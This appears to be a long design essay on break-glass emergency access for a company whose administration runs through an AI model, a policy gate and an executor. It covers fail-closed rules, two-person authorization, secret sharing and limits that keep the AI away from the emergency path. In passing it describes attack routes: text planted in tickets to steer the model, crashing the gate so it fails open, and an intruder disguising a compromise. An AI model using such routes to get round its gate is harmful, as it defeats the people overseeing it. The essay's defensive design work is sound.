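After its outages, Cloudflare decided that its traffic software should fail open. If a configuration file is corrupt, the software should return to a known good state or pass traffic without a bot score, instead of dropping requests as it did before. Some services will probably let customers choose whether to fail open or closed. Failing open makes sense for a website, because an unscored visitor is usually harmless and blocking every visitor makes the site useless.

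An unchecked administrative command is much more dangerous, since a single one can delete a database. Failing open would also give attackers a reason to crash the gate. Someone who had planted text in a ticket could do this, perhaps by flooding the gate with requests, and the model's next proposal would go straight to the executor. The interface should therefore fail closed for anything that changes a target system or reads protected data.

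The company can make outages less frequent by having the gate keep using the last valid set of rules if someone publishes a corrupt one, as Cloudflare plans to have its software do with configuration files. The old rules may still give access to an employee who lost it an hour ago, so the company would want to limit how long the gate uses them.

Failing closed can also do harm, as it did with Facebook's DNS servers. The rule that made each site withdraw was sensible for a fault at one site, but disastrous when every site withdrew at once. The example company's gate blocks the restart of a replica unless it can confirm that the other one is healthy. This normally prevents an outage, but if a network fault hides the state of all 12 systems, the gate will block every repair that needs such a check, including the one that would restore the network.

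Failing open would not solve this either. If the network or the executor is down, Priya's requests still can't reach the database. If the company has shut the interface down because of an intruder, failing open could let the intruder's requests through. In both cases, Priya needs a route to the database that bypasses the interface and still works when the company's main network and login service are down.

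## An emergency path that is off by default and independent of the AI

The emergency path is a pre-arranged set of devices, network routes and permissions that lets named operators administer the 12 target systems without the model, the policy gate or the executor. It stays closed until two authorised people open it, and it closes automatically after a fixed time.

At the example company, the path runs through an *emergency gateway*, a small machine with no AI on it. Once two people have opened the path, the gateway issues short-lived certificates to the operators doing the repair. Each target system checks these certificates itself and accepts emergency logins only from the gateway.

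### Bypassing the normal check or replacing it

Engineers call such a route *break-glass* access, after fire alarms with a glass cover. Barrett and colleagues define it as emergency access that bypasses the authorization system completely. A complete bypass works whatever has gone wrong with authorization, including a faulty update that refuses everyone. But it also admits anyone else who finds it, so the company has to rely on keeping other people away from it.

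The gateway replaces the normal check with a different one, so an intruder who reaches it still needs a valid key. But the company then has a second check to maintain, which can also fail. If a database no longer recognises the gateway's certificates, Priya can't get in by either route.

Google says in its recovery advice that emergency access policies must be as strong as the normal ones, though they may be less convenient or offer fewer features. Its engineers need another person's approval even for an emergency shell on a production machine. The one exception is a lockout, when a single person may log in with SSH keys that Google keeps offline on tamper-resistant hardware. A strict approval rule can itself lock everyone out, so the example company may also want such a last resort.

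### What "off" can mean

Companies use "disabled" for several arrangements, listed here from weakest to strongest. The times are illustrative.

| When the path is closed | Time to open | What an attacker must defeat | What else must work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The account is active, with its password sealed in a safe | 5 to 15 minutes | The password, and a second factor if there is one | The login page, and access to the safe |
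| Nobody can assume the role | 5 to 10 minutes | An administrator's account that can add people to the role | The service that stores the role's membership |
| The network route is off | 5 to 20 minutes | The control that turns it on, then the login behind it | A way to use that control when the main network is down |
| The console requires someone to be there | 30 minutes to several hours | Locks and guards, then the console's login | Transport, doors, and someone with permission to enter |

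An emergency account with a sealed password is still active, because it accepts that password at any time. The security company NVISO (2024) describes the usual emergency account in Microsoft's cloud as having no second factor and a long password split among several people. No single holder could log in, but an attacker who reset the password wouldn't need any of the pieces. Microsoft decided in 2024 to require a second factor, which forced customers to change this practice.

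AWS's *Summary of emergency access configuration* gives an example of an emergency role that nobody can assume by default. The company creates an emergency group with no members, and an administrator adds trusted people during a disruption. Until then, a stolen operator password gives no emergency access. The company's identity provider, the service that confirms who its staff are, stores the group's membership, so the method fails if that service is down, and an attacker who controls the service can join the group.

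An emergency role can also be unused but still enabled. AWS's *Break-glass access for Amazon EKS when federated identity fails* recommends creating the role in advance and leaving it dormant, but any operator with permission to assume it can do so at any time after entering a recent second-factor code.

If the network route is off, even someone with a valid key can't connect. Staff need a way to turn the route on during a network failure, perhaps over a mobile connection, and this control is another entry point to protect.

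Requiring physical presence gives the strongest protection against a distant attacker. Oracle describes an emergency key that three people use together in a dedicated room. But entry to the building may depend on the system that has failed. *Building emergency pathways in your software (never to be used)* describes a hypothetical case in which an expired certificate locks engineers out of both their servers and the data centre, because the doors check the same login. The example company can't visit the machines it rents, but it could keep the gateway's controls in a locked room.

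The company could combine these methods by leaving the gateway's route off and having the gateway issue no certificates while the path is closed. If it opens the path six times a year for four hours each, the path is exposed for 24 hours a year, compared with 8,760 for an account that is always active. An attacker with a stolen emergency key would have to wait for the company to open the path or cause it to do so.

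### Tracing what the path depends on

The company can check that the path is independent by working backward from the last step, Priya typing a command on the database server. It lists what has to work for her to do that, then what each of those things depends on, until it reaches things that neither the interface nor its login service can affect. This can reveal circular dependencies. *Building emergency pathways in your software (never to be used)* gives the example of a login service that keeps its data in a database cluster. The cluster uses the login service to check who is connecting, so if both stop, neither can start.

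| What Priya needs | How it may depend on the interface | What to use instead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Login | The company login service needs a repair that only the interface can make | Hardware keys that the gateway checks itself |
| Network | Her connection passes through a router that the interface administers | A separate internet line, with a mobile connection as backup |
| Name resolution | One of the 12 target systems translates "payments replica 2" into an address | A printed list of numeric addresses |
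| Secrets store | Only the executor can open the store that holds the passwords | Keys in safes or with the operators on call |
| Device | Her laptop won't connect until the company's management software approves it | A dedicated laptop that can work offline |
| Chat tool | Staff sign in to it through the failed login service | Phone numbers on paper, and a second mobile carrier |

Google likewise warns that emergency credentials can't come from the usual single sign-on unless the company builds a version with few dependencies. AWS says network access is the prerequisite that companies most often miss, because they restore an operator's permissions without checking that the operator can reach the system. Microsoft recommends that a device used for emergency sign-in have two network connections that don't share a cause of failure, such as office Wi-Fi and a mobile network. Rogers' engineers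 lost phone service along with the network they were repairing, so the example company's mobile backup should use a different carrier from its internet line.

An emergency path can depend on chat, which is easy to overlook because requesting access feels separate from having it. In AWS's *Emergency failover process*, users request emergency access through an existing channel such as email or Slack. This works only if the channel is still up, and Google also asks what responders would do if an attacker were reading their messages. Phone conferences are an older alternative, but many now run over the internet.

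Operators also need access to the emergency instructions. According to AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks*, the most common and most dangerous mistake is to store these instructions in a system that depends on the infrastructure they are meant to work around. AWS recommends storing them independently of the agent and giving on-call operators an offline copy.

The interface could also damage the emergency path. The executor can change the target systems, so an intruder who captures it might delete the settings that let the gateway in, and the company would find out only when it needed them. AWS's *SEC03-BP03 Establish emergency access process* recommends organisation-wide rules that forbid anyone from deleting or changing the emergency roles in a company's cloud accounts. On an ordinary server, however, an executor with full administrator rights can undo almost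 any local rule. The company should therefore give the executor narrower rights and have a separate machine check regularly that the settings are still there.

The AI must not be able to open the emergency path. It should not hold an emergency key or belong to an emergency group. AWS describes an emergency role given to automation as "a standing administrative credential with a misleading name".

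### Google's four guidelines and Cloudflare's 18 services

Barrett and colleagues give four guidelines for break-glass access. The company should restrict it tightly, usually to the reliability engineers who keep the service running. For the kind of network Google uses, it should work only from a few physically protected locations, which they call "panic rooms". Staff should closely monitor every use, and the teams that run production services should regularly test that the access works.

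Google's panic rooms are a fallback for its normal access controls, which check the person and the device and give an engineer no extra privileges for being inside a Google office. If those checks stop working, location is one of the few things left to trust, and the room's locks and guards make it more trustworthy. The example company could equip a locked room with a dedicated line, but an engineer called at three in the morning would have to travel there.

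Cloudflare found that its emergency access was too restricted, with only a handful of people able to use it and few tools available to them. After the outages of late 2025, the company audited the tools that staff need to see, debug and change production systems. It then built backup authorization pathways for 18 key services, supported by emergency scripts and proxies, and wanted more people to be able to use them.

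Letting more people use an emergency path doesn't require giving each of them more power, so wider access doesn't have to conflict with Google's first guideline. The example company could authorise eight of its 40 operators, enough to cover nights and holidays, and limit each use of the path to some of the systems. Cloudflare's account doesn't describe how its new pathways check who is using them, so their strength can't be compared with that of the normal route.

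### Microsoft's and AWS's emergency accounts

Cloud providers have for years advised customers on emergency accounts, mainly for use when a company's login service fails. AWS's *Break glass access* describes permanent emergency users who can take on powerful roles across a company's cloud accounts. Microsoft's advice is similar, with some useful differences.

| | Microsoft | AWS |
| --- | --- | --- |
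| Number | Two or more accounts | At least two users |
| Power before an emergency | Full administrator role, permanently active | Users can assume an emergency role |
| Proof of identity | A hardware passkey or certificate, unlike the method administrators normally use | A password and a hardware key, often held by different people |
| Normal restrictions | Exempt from sign-in policies that could block them | Emergency roles can bypass organisation-wide restrictions |
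| Alerts | On every sign-in | When someone uses an emergency role |

Microsoft keeps the role permanently active because stronger protection can cause a lockout. In one case it describes, every administrator role requires activation, and activation requires approval. If nobody has named an approver, the active administrators become the approvers, but there aren't any, so nobody can approve an activation. The example company could be locked out the same way if the people who open the emergency path had to look up their own permissions in a system that was closed.

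Microsoft has also changed its advice on second factors. In 2024, it told customers to exempt emergency accounts from policies requiring a second factor and to protect the accounts in some other way. It now recommends using a passkey or certificate, which counts as the mandatory second factor. Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* still recommends exempting at least one account, so a company that follows it may have an emergency account that no longer works.

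Microsoft also lets companies choose between shared credentials in a safe and individual emergency accounts. Individual accounts show who acted and can be used from home, which would suit the example company's on-call operators. Each operator could carry a hardware key and a dedicated laptop during a shift, with spares in the safes.

These accounts would give the company's operators access to the cloud console, but the servers, databases and network devices also need to accept the gateway's certificates. The accounts can also be extremely powerful. AWS recommends keeping emergency users in the management account, where its organisation-wide restrictions don't apply and an administrator has privileged status across the whole organisation.

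### A few repair tools or full administrator power

A narrow emergency path may not include the tool needed to fix the fault, but a broad one brings back the exposure that consolidation removed, because one person with one session can again do almost anything without going through the gate. Barrett and colleagues warn that broad emergency access often skips some or all safety checks, so it also leaves more room for mistakes.

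AWS considers full administrator power usually the right choice for recovering a broken Kubernetes cluster (a group of machines that run a company's software), because the fault could be anywhere in the cluster. That justifies full power on the broken system, but not on the other 11. AWS's *How to create your emergency access configuration* divides emergency access by account and gives each account a read-only role and an operations role. The example company could start with read-only access to all 12 systems, which is often enough to find the fault. It could then open repair tools on one group of three systems, and allow full administrator power there only if the tools aren't enough.

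Suppose there is a 0.5% chance each year that someone misuses the emergency path. If the path exposes all 12 systems, it adds 12 × 0.005 = 0.06 systems to the expected yearly loss. The old 36 paths had an expected loss of 0.36 systems, so an interface that exposes all 12 systems now breaks even at a 2.5% yearly chance of a breach instead of 3%. If each opening exposes only three systems, the path adds 0.015 and the break-even chance is about 2.9%. These illustrative figures assume that the groups are separate, but full power over a network device may let someone intercept traffic for all 12 systems.

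The company can choose the repair tools as Cloudflare did, by listing what its operators need during an outage. Past incidents are a good source for this list. If restarting services, reverting configuration and correcting routes would have fixed nine of the last ten incidents, those actions belong on the list. Full power has to remain possible for incidents like the tenth, which those actions would not have fixed.

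The tools should also be familiar. Google advises making emergency procedures as similar as possible to normal ones so that responders can rely on habit, and it built an emergency mode into the browser extensions its staff already use. Familiarity is harder to achieve at the example company, because Priya may not remember the database's commands after two years of typing requests in English. The repair tools could use the same names and forms as the gate's fixed list of operations, so that "restart replica" looks the same in both. They should still run from a separate copy of the software, because a bad update to a shared copy could break both.

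### When to open it

Without a clear rule for switching to manual procedures, operators may lose half an hour arguing about whether the situation is serious enough. AWS gives two example triggers: an agent error rate above 50% for 15 minutes, or complete unavailability of the agent's infrastructure for 5 minutes. It also recommends automated alerts that identify which condition has occurred.

If operators send only one request in 15 minutes at night and it fails, the error rate is 100%. A monitor outside the interface could send a harmless test request every minute, so that the trigger requires at least eight failures out of 15. A correct refusal by the gate shouldn't count as an error. The test should use the form that bypasses the model, because a model outage shouldn't open the path while the gate and executor still work.

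Meeting the condition should allow two people to open the path but shouldn't open it automatically, because operators can usually wait if the interface is down and all 12 systems are healthy. AWS also recommends written steps for confirming an emergency, such as checking that both the main and the standby identity provider are unavailable. With a five-minute trigger and ten minutes to open the path, Priya could enter her first command 15 minutes after a complete failure. With the error-rate trigger, it would take 25 minutes.

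A suspected compromise needs a separate trigger, because an interface under an intruder's control may have an error rate of zero. Staff should act immediately on evidence such as a database change with no matching request, the executor's credentials appearing on an unknown machine, or a change to the gate's rules that nobody reviewed. They should block the executor's access before opening the emergency path. If they suspect that the login service or the chat tool is also compromised, they should coordinate these steps by phone.

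Staff can reasonably shut out the executor on weaker evidence than they would need to open full administrator access. If they shut it out by mistake, the company loses its interface for some hours, but opening administrator access unnecessarily gives an attacker a new opportunity.

### Automatic expiry

Under AWS's *Return to normal operations*, an administrator tells emergency users to sign out and then turns off the emergency sign-in route by hand, preferably after working hours. The administrator could easily forget to do this at the end of a long outage. At the example company, emergency access instead has an end time from the moment it is opened, and it stops then unless two people renew it.

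Expiry can also lock operators out in the middle of a repair. Google calls short-lived credentials a "time bomb" if the outage lasts longer than they do, so it accepts emergency credentials that outlast any outage it expects. Microsoft says that emergency credentials must not expire. Both concerns apply to the credential used to start an emergency session, and the session itself can still be short. AWS lets a company set the maximum session for an emergency role at between one and 12 hours, and an operator can request as little as 15 minutes.

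The example company can therefore use hardware keys that don't expire and have the gateway issue certificates that last four hours. A 26-hour outage like the one at Rogers would require six renewals. The gateway should warn operators half an hour before a certificate expires so that they don't lose access partway through a database repair.

Some systems check a certificate only at login, so a remote shell could stay open after its certificate expires. The gateway has to close those connections. Expiry also depends on correct clocks. A server whose clock is six hours fast would reject a new four-hour certificate as already expired. Operators need a way to correct the clock, such as the server's local console, and a list of cancelled keys that works even when the clock is wrong.

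### If the attacker causes the outage

An attacker who can't get past the gate might disable the interface in the hope that staff will open an easier route. This objection is serious because an outage is much easier to cause than a break-in. AWS's *SEC10-BP05 Pre-provision access* lists a denial-of-service attack, in which someone overwhelms a system with traffic, among the situations that call for break-glass access.

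Google gives an example of how an outage can weaken security. A database of cancelled credentials might accept every properly signed credential when it can't reach its time service. An attacker with a cancelled credential could then flood the connection to that service, and the credential would work again for as long as the flood lasted. Google suggests that each server keep a copy of the latest list of cancelled credentials and go on using it. The emergency gateway should do the same for its own keys. Google also warns against special accounts that can't be cancelled through the normal process, because they are especially attractive to attackers.

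How much an attacker gains by taking down the interface depends on what they already have. If they have stolen Priya's normal password, the outage doesn't help them log in, because the gateway doesn't accept that password. They could phone an operator, pretend to be a colleague and ask for a code, but a hardware passkey has no code to read out.

The attacker does gain something if they control one of the dedicated laptops or are one of the eight authorised operators, because no gate checks the commands they send. Two-person activation makes this harder, but the second person may approve opening the path without watching each command. Limiting the session to one group and to repair tools reduces the damage. Staff should also treat an outage with no known cause as a possible attack and begin with read-only access, even if that delays the repair by a few minutes.

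Keeping the emergency path closed throughout a suspected attack wouldn't be safer, because anyone able to flood the interface could then lock all 40 operators out of their systems for as long as they liked.

### Specification for the example company

All numbers in this specification are illustrative.

| Item | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Purpose | Repair the 12 target systems when the interface can't do it or the company distrusts it. No routine work. |
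| Route | Two gateways without AI, at separate sites, each with its own internet line and a mobile backup |
| When closed | The network route to the gateways is off, and no valid emergency certificates exist |
| People | Eight operators may use the path. Two authorised people must act to open it. |
| Keys and devices | Operators on call carry a hardware key and a dedicated laptop. Spares are in safes at two sites. |
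| Offline material | Printed instructions, numeric addresses and phone numbers |
| Outage trigger | The gate or executor is down for 5 minutes, or more than half of the test requests fail for 15 minutes, and a repair can't wait |
| Compromise trigger | Credible evidence that an intruder controls the interface or the login service. No waiting period, but staff shut out the executor first. |
| Scope | Read-only access to all 12 systems, then repair tools on one group of three. Full administrator power on that group needs a separate decision by two people. |
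| Expiry | Four hours, or one hour for full administrator power. Two people must renew it. |
| Limits on the interface | The model and executor hold no emergency keys and can't change the gateways. A separate machine checks every hour that all 12 systems still accept the gateways' certificates. |
| Alerts | Every opening sends a message to all eight operators and the security staff, without using the interface |
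| Target time | First command within 15 minutes of a complete failure |

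## Requiring two people to open the emergency path

Opening the emergency path requires two of the eight authorised operators, so an attacker who steals one operator's hardware key and laptop cannot bypass the policy gate without a second operator's approval. The rule also stops a dishonest operator from acting alone, and it gives a colleague the chance to tell a hasty operator that the interface is already recovering.

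It doesn't stop two dishonest operators who work together, or an attacker who takes over both people's devices.

The company keeps spare hardware keys in safes, and an operator who took one could use it to approve their own request. The gateway should therefore tie each key to a named person and reject a request if both keys belong to the same person. An administrator who can register keys could still register one under an invented name, so registering a key should also require two people.

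### The NIST control

SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, calls this rule *dual authorization*. The control, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, requires two authorised people to approve the privileged commands or other actions that an organisation selects. The example company would select opening the emergency path, renewing it, moving to full administrator power, and registering a key.

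A related control for system changes, described in myctrl.tools' *CM-5(4) Dual Authorization*, requires both people to have the expertise to judge whether a change is correct and makes both accountable for it. By that standard, a duty manager who can't read a database's error messages shouldn't be the second approver, however senior they are.

Both controls suggest rotating the duty to reduce the risk of collusion. Rotation helps only if people who are off duty can't approve. If all eight operators can approve at any time, two conspirators don't have to wait for the rota to pair them. Limiting approval to two operators each week prevents a dishonest operator from choosing an accomplice, but the path stays closed if either of the two misses a phone call.

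NIST used to tell organisations not to require dual authorization when public or environmental safety needs an immediate response, and Tenable's *AC 3(2)* has this older wording. NIST now only asks them to consider the risk of requiring it. An outage of the example company's payments service would be expensive but probably not dangerous, so the company has less reason to let one person act alone than a hospital or a power station would.

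### Four ways to require two people

| Mechanism | Does it work when the company login service is down? | If one person loses their part | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approval in software | Only if the approval program checks identities itself | The company issues a new login | An administrator of the program may be able to forge an approval |
| Two hardware keys | Yes, if the emergency equipment checks the keys itself | Another key holder can act | The key doesn't show its owner what it is approving |
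| Split password | Yes, if the target system accepts a local password | Nobody can get in | Each half makes the rest easier to guess |
| Secret sharing, two of three | Yes, if staff can combine the shares offline | The other two holders can act | Combining the shares puts the whole secret on one machine |

Approval in software is the most familiar method because the interface uses it for routine requests. Priya requests access on a web page, which can show a colleague which systems she wants, for how long and why, and the colleague approves there. But such pages usually verify both people's identities through the company login service, and the emergency path has to open even when that service is down.

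With hardware keys, each person uses their own key to sign a request that specifies the systems, the level of access and the end time. The gateway's network route is off until two people have acted, so the control that turns on the route has to check both signatures. It needs only a stored list of the eight operators' public keys, which can verify signatures but can't create them.

A split password needs no special equipment, but it is weaker than it seems. A random password of 12 letters and digits has about 3 × 10²¹ possibilities, but someone who holds six of the characters has only about 57 billion left to try. A computer with a stolen copy of the scrambled password can test that many quickly. After the first use, one or both people may also know the whole password, so the company has to change it.

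### Shamir's secret sharing

Secret sharing avoids the problem of the guessable half. In *How to Share a Secret*, Shamir (1979) showed how to divide a secret into pieces so that a chosen number of them recover it, while any smaller number reveal nothing. Physical locks can do something similar but soon become impractical. A cabinet that any six of eleven scientists can open, but no five can, needs at least 462 locks and 252 keys per scientist.

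The two-person version works because it takes two points to determine a straight line. Suppose the secret is 9. The company picks a random number, say 5, and uses the line 9 + 5*x*. At *x* = 1, 2 and 3 the line has the values 14, 19 and 24, and each of three people receives one of these as a share. The holders of 14 and 19 can see that the line rises by 5 at each step, so they subtract 5 from 14 to get the secret, 9.

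In ordinary arithmetic, a single share reveals something about the secret. If the holder of 14 knows that the line rises, they can tell that the secret is less than 14. Shamir therefore uses arithmetic that wraps round at a prime number, as a clock wraps round at 12. With the prime 17, the shares become 14, 2 and 7. For each possible secret from 0 to 16, exactly one line passes through both that secret and the first share. All 17 lines are equally likely, so the holder of the first share learns nothing about the secret.

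Any two shares still recover the secret. Going from 14 to 7 is a rise of 10, because 14 + 10 = 24, which wraps round to 7. That rise covers two steps, so each step is 5 and the secret is 14 − 5 = 9. A real secret would need a far larger prime.

A two-of-three scheme still works if one share is lost, and it stays secure if a thief gets one of the other two. For its 2025 election, the International Association for Cryptologic Research gave each of three trustees part of the key for counting the votes. It required all three parts so that no two trustees could collude. One trustee lost their part, which made the result technically impossible to obtain, according to the association's announcement, reproduced in *When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025). *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) reports that the association decided to hold the election again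 with a two-of-three scheme. One lost part can no longer prevent the count, but two trustees can now collude.

Secret sharing has two drawbacks for an emergency path. Whoever controls the machine that combines the shares can keep a copy of the secret. In Shamir's example, a company's cheque-signing device builds the key from three executives' cards and later destroys it, so the company has to trust the device. The recovered secret is also the same whichever two people supplied the shares, so a target system that accepts it can't identify them.

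The company can issue new shares for the same secret, and the old shares won't combine with the new ones. But two old shares still reveal the secret together, so the company has to change the secret if two may have leaked. Shamir also describes giving senior people more than one share. The example company shouldn't do this, because a manager with two shares could open the path alone.

Hardware keys are therefore better for opening the emergency path, while secret sharing suits something the company will rarely need, such as a backup of the key the gateways use to sign certificates.

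### How many people should hold keys

More key holders make it easier to find two people in an emergency, but they also create more pairs who could collude. Suppose each holder has a 0.7 probability of being reachable within 15 minutes, independently of the others. With three holders, the chance of reaching at least two is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³, or about 78%. With six, it is 1 − 0.3⁶ − 6 × 0.7 × 0.3⁵, or about 99%.

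The last column of the table gives the chance that an attacker gains control of the keys and laptops of at least two holders in the same year, if the chance for each holder is 1% per year. All the probabilities are illustrative.

| Key holders | Chance of reaching two in 15 minutes | Possible colluding pairs | Chance that an attacker controls two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 49% | 1 | 0.01% |
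| 3 | 78% | 3 | 0.03% |
| 6 | 99% | 15 | 0.15% |
| 8 | 99.9% | 28 | 0.27% |

Going from three holders to six multiplies the number of pairs by five and raises the chance of two stolen keys by about the same factor, though that chance remains small. If one key were enough to open the path, eight holders would give an attacker a 7.7% chance of opening it each year, nearly 30 times the chance when two keys are required.

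The company can also make its existing holders easier to reach. If three people each have a 90% chance of answering, the chance of reaching at least two is 97%, almost as good as with six people at 70% each. Only three different pairs could then open the path, instead of 15. Paying existing holders to be on call may therefore be safer than adding more holders.

These estimates depend on the holders being unreachable for separate reasons. Suppose the phone network is down in 10% of emergencies, and each person is still reachable 70% of the time on average. The chance of reaching two of three hardly changes, at 79%. The chance of reaching two of six drops from 99% to 90%, and adding more holders can't raise it above that, because nobody can be reached when the network is down.

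The 10% could be too low for a company whose emergencies are often network failures, because these can also cut off phones, as happened to Rogers's engineers. A public holiday or a team dinner could also make holders unreachable at the same time. The company could put its on-call holders on different mobile carriers and agree on a place for them to go, without waiting for a call, if their phones are dead.

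### Whether a second person catches mistakes

A second key hinders a thief even if the person holding it has poor judgement. Preventing a hasty mistake is harder, because the second person has to notice it. Hospitals have studied this problem for years, since two nurses often check a drug before one of them gives it.

At a children's hospital in Sydney, observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in 2016. A reviewer who didn't know which doses had been double-checked then compared them with the patients' records. Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of these, in which the first nurse doesn't tell the second what to expect. The nurses did this for only 36 doses, or 1%. For another 92.5%, the first nurse gave the second some of the details in advance.

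For these doses, the observers found 72 errors per 100 with a double-check and 71 per 100 without one. Only 231 doses lacked a complete check, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. When the check was optional, there were 29 errors per 100 doses with it and 37 without it. Nurses may have chosen to check the doses for which a second look was most useful.

Other hospital studies are inconclusive. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) reviewed 13 of them and rated three as good quality. One of the three linked double-checking with fewer errors, one found no link, and one measured only how often nurses followed the policy. None of the 13 examined whether double-checking reduced harm to patients.

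Simulations, in which researchers plant the errors, give more encouraging results. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) assigned emergency and critical care nurses to work with or without a double check. According to the patient safety organisation ECRI, the double check raised detection of a wrong vial from 54% to 100%, but detection of a wrong dose only from 9% to 33%. The wrong dose was probably harder to spot because nurses had to calculate the correct dose from the patient's weight.

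Another 2026 simulation tested 82 nurses both alone and in pairs that checked independently. Error detection rose from 66.3% alone to 77.7% in pairs, and each set of drugs took about five minutes longer to check. The whole benefit came from nurses with at least five years' experience. Less experienced nurses caught fewer errors as the first of two checkers than alone, which suggests they relied on their partner.

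The results are worst under emergency pressure. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that a double-check could have caught before the drug reached the patient. The nurses caught none of them, although they had checked the step containing the error in 14 cases.

These findings apply only partly to the emergency path. A nurse compares a dose with a written order, whereas the second operator has to judge whether there is an emergency. Nurses also check drugs many times a day, so the check can become a habit, while the example company might open its path six times a year. The nurses were looking for a colleague's honest mistakes, so the studies can't show how well a second person would spot a deliberate lie.

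An independent check probably matters in both settings. If Priya phones a colleague and says "the gate is down, please approve", she has told the colleague what to find. The colleague should look at the outside monitor and record what it shows before reading Priya's explanation. This took five minutes in the 2026 simulation, which would be half of the ten minutes the company allows for opening the path.

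Specific questions also help. ECRI describes a test in which a second nurse used a checklist to look for drugs meant for a different patient. Nurses caught 15% of these errors with an ordinary checklist and 80% with one that included an instruction to verify the patient's identity. The approval screen could similarly display the questions "Which three systems will this path open?" and "Have staff shut out the executor?" A general question such as "Is this request appropriate?" would probably achieve little.

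### Pressure to approve and identical laptops

A second operator who notices a problem may still approve the request. Barrett and colleagues point out that an engineer may not feel comfortable refusing a manager, a senior colleague or someone standing over their desk, and they consider a two-person rule of little value in a company where people can't say no. They suggest letting approvers refer a request to a security or investigations team afterwards, or having someone independent check some or all approvals.

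At the example company, an approver should face no penalty for refusing, and Priya should be free to ask someone else. The control should still record the refusal and show it to the next person she asks, since otherwise a dishonest operator could keep asking approvers until one agreed.

An attacker can also get around the second person by compromising that person's computer. Barrett and colleagues warn that in a large organisation, all the approvers tend to use the same centrally managed workstations, so an attacker who can compromise one can often compromise several. The example company's eight dedicated laptops probably have the same problem, because someone set them all up the same way. If one flaw has a 0.5% chance each year of exposing all eight, the attacker's chance of controlling two rises from 0.27% to about 0.77%, and nearly two thirds of that risk comes from the shared flaw.

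Giving everyone a second, more secure workstation would help, but Barrett and colleagues found that people come to want the same features on both machines and that companies lose interest in paying for the extra equipment. They recommend confirming risky actions on a hardened phone instead. An engineer starts a risky action on a desktop computer, and a separate service shows the same action on the engineer's phone. The production system acts only when that service supplies a signed approval. Staff tolerate tight restrictions, such as a short list of permitted apps and a limited set of network connections, more readily on a phone than on a computer.

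Barrett and colleagues call this *three-factor authorization*. By itself it doesn't stop a dishonest insider, who can confirm their own request. They therefore suggest that the requester confirm by phone and a second person give ordinary web approval. An attacker who controlled every laptop would then still need the requester's phone, and an insider would need a colleague's approval. Two colluding insiders could get past both checks.

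The phone makes up for the main weakness of hardware keys because it shows Priya what she is approving even if her laptop displays something false. The example company's usual notification service may be down, so the phone needs another way to receive the request. It could connect directly to the control that opens the path, or read the request from a code on the laptop's screen if the mobile network has failed too.

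### Whether an AI may be one of the two

An AI approver could answer within seconds at any hour, so Priya would never have to wait for a second person as long as the AI was running. It could also compare her request with the monitoring data faster than a colleague who has just woken up, and it wouldn't have a career to protect when a manager asked for something suspicious.

But the company opens the emergency path when the interface is down or when the company has reason to distrust it. If the interface's own model is one of the two approvers, an intruder who has taken over the interface may already control that approval and need only one stolen key. A network failure could also cut off the AI along with everything else.

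The case for an AI approver is stronger when only the policy gate has failed, because the model may still be working normally. But the control would have to distinguish this kind of emergency from others, and an intruder in the interface would try to disguise the incident as an ordinary gate failure.

A different model on a separate machine would share fewer causes of failure with the interface, but replacing the second person with it would still weaken the rule's protection against insiders. A dishonest operator could try to deceive the model instead of having to recruit a colleague, who might report them. Shlegeris argues that insiders get few attempts, which offers some protection, but an insider who waited for a real outage could truthfully cite it and might need only one attempt. NIST's wording also calls for two individuals, and a company can't hold a model accountable as it can an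 employee.

The AI shouldn't count as one of the two people, but it can help them by collecting the relevant logs or warning that a request looks unusual. The second operator should check the request independently before reading the AI's summary, which could bias them just as a colleague's explanation would. The AI also shouldn't have a veto, because an attacker who controlled it could keep the emergency path closed.

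### One operator on the night shift

Priya may be the only operator awake when the interface fails. If she is one of three key holders, she has a 91% chance of reaching at least one of the other two within 15 minutes. With eight key holders, the chance is above 99.9% if the phones work.

Finding a second person can take a while, even in the same building. Patient Safety Solutions describes a time study in which nurses took 7.5 minutes on average to find a second nurse, with a range of two to 32 minutes. Their computers stayed locked while they looked. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* lists the lack of a second nurse, frequent interruptions and heavy workloads among the reasons nurses skip double-checks. A lone operator in an outage could face all three and would be tempted to bypass the rule.

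Waiting is the simplest option and often the right one. If one payments replica has failed and the other is carrying the traffic, half an hour's delay does little harm. A more permissive version would let Priya's request take effect after 30 minutes unless another holder objected. This would help if the other holders were asleep, but it would help a thief with one stolen key just as much, since the thief could choose a time when they were asleep or cut off their phones first. The system should therefore never grant full administrator power just because nobody objected.

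Remote approval covers most nights, because the on-call holders already carry a hardware key and a laptop. The second operator should phone Priya on a number from the printed list before approving, in case someone else has her key. An approver at home may know less about the situation than a colleague in the room, but nobody is there in person to pressure them into approving.

The company could also let Priya act alone with reduced powers. She might be allowed to read the status and error logs of all 12 systems, but not customer records, and to make a few easily reversed repairs, such as moving traffic back to a healthy replica. For emergency work through a monitored proxy, Barrett and colleagues suggest letting the administrator connect only to the relevant machines, blocking the computer's internet access, and requiring a colleague to approve each command. The first two restrictions would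 suit Priya's session from the start, but command approval would have to wait until a colleague is available.

Priya could combine these options by starting at once with reduced powers and diagnosing the fault while the on-call holder gets to a laptop. Together they could then open the repair tools. Her initial solo access is an exception to the rule that nobody opens the path alone, so it needs its own short expiry, and its alert should go to all eight operators.

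Priya may need to act alone if the phones are dead, nobody comes to the meeting place and the damage is getting worse. NIST distinguishes emergency accounts from *accounts of last resort*. Organisations create emergency accounts for a crisis and should disable them automatically after a set time, while accounts of last resort stay available for occasions such as a network failure. The example company could keep one last-resort credential in a sealed container at a guarded site, where a guard who isn't an operator checks Priya's identity and records the time. The guard can't judge whether her repair is sensible, but a thief with only her key and laptop would have to come in person and pass for her.

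## Separate audit, drills and the return to normal

Once the emergency path is open, no policy gate checks operators' commands. The company needs a reliable record of those commands, but an operator with full administrator power over a server can edit its logs. The interface can't safely keep the record either, because it may be down, and an intruder who controls it could delete evidence or add false entries that blame an operator.

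The example company should therefore keep the emergency record on a separate machine. Neither the eight authorised operators nor the interface should be able to change anything on it, and the staff who run it shouldn't hold emergency keys.

### What goes into the record

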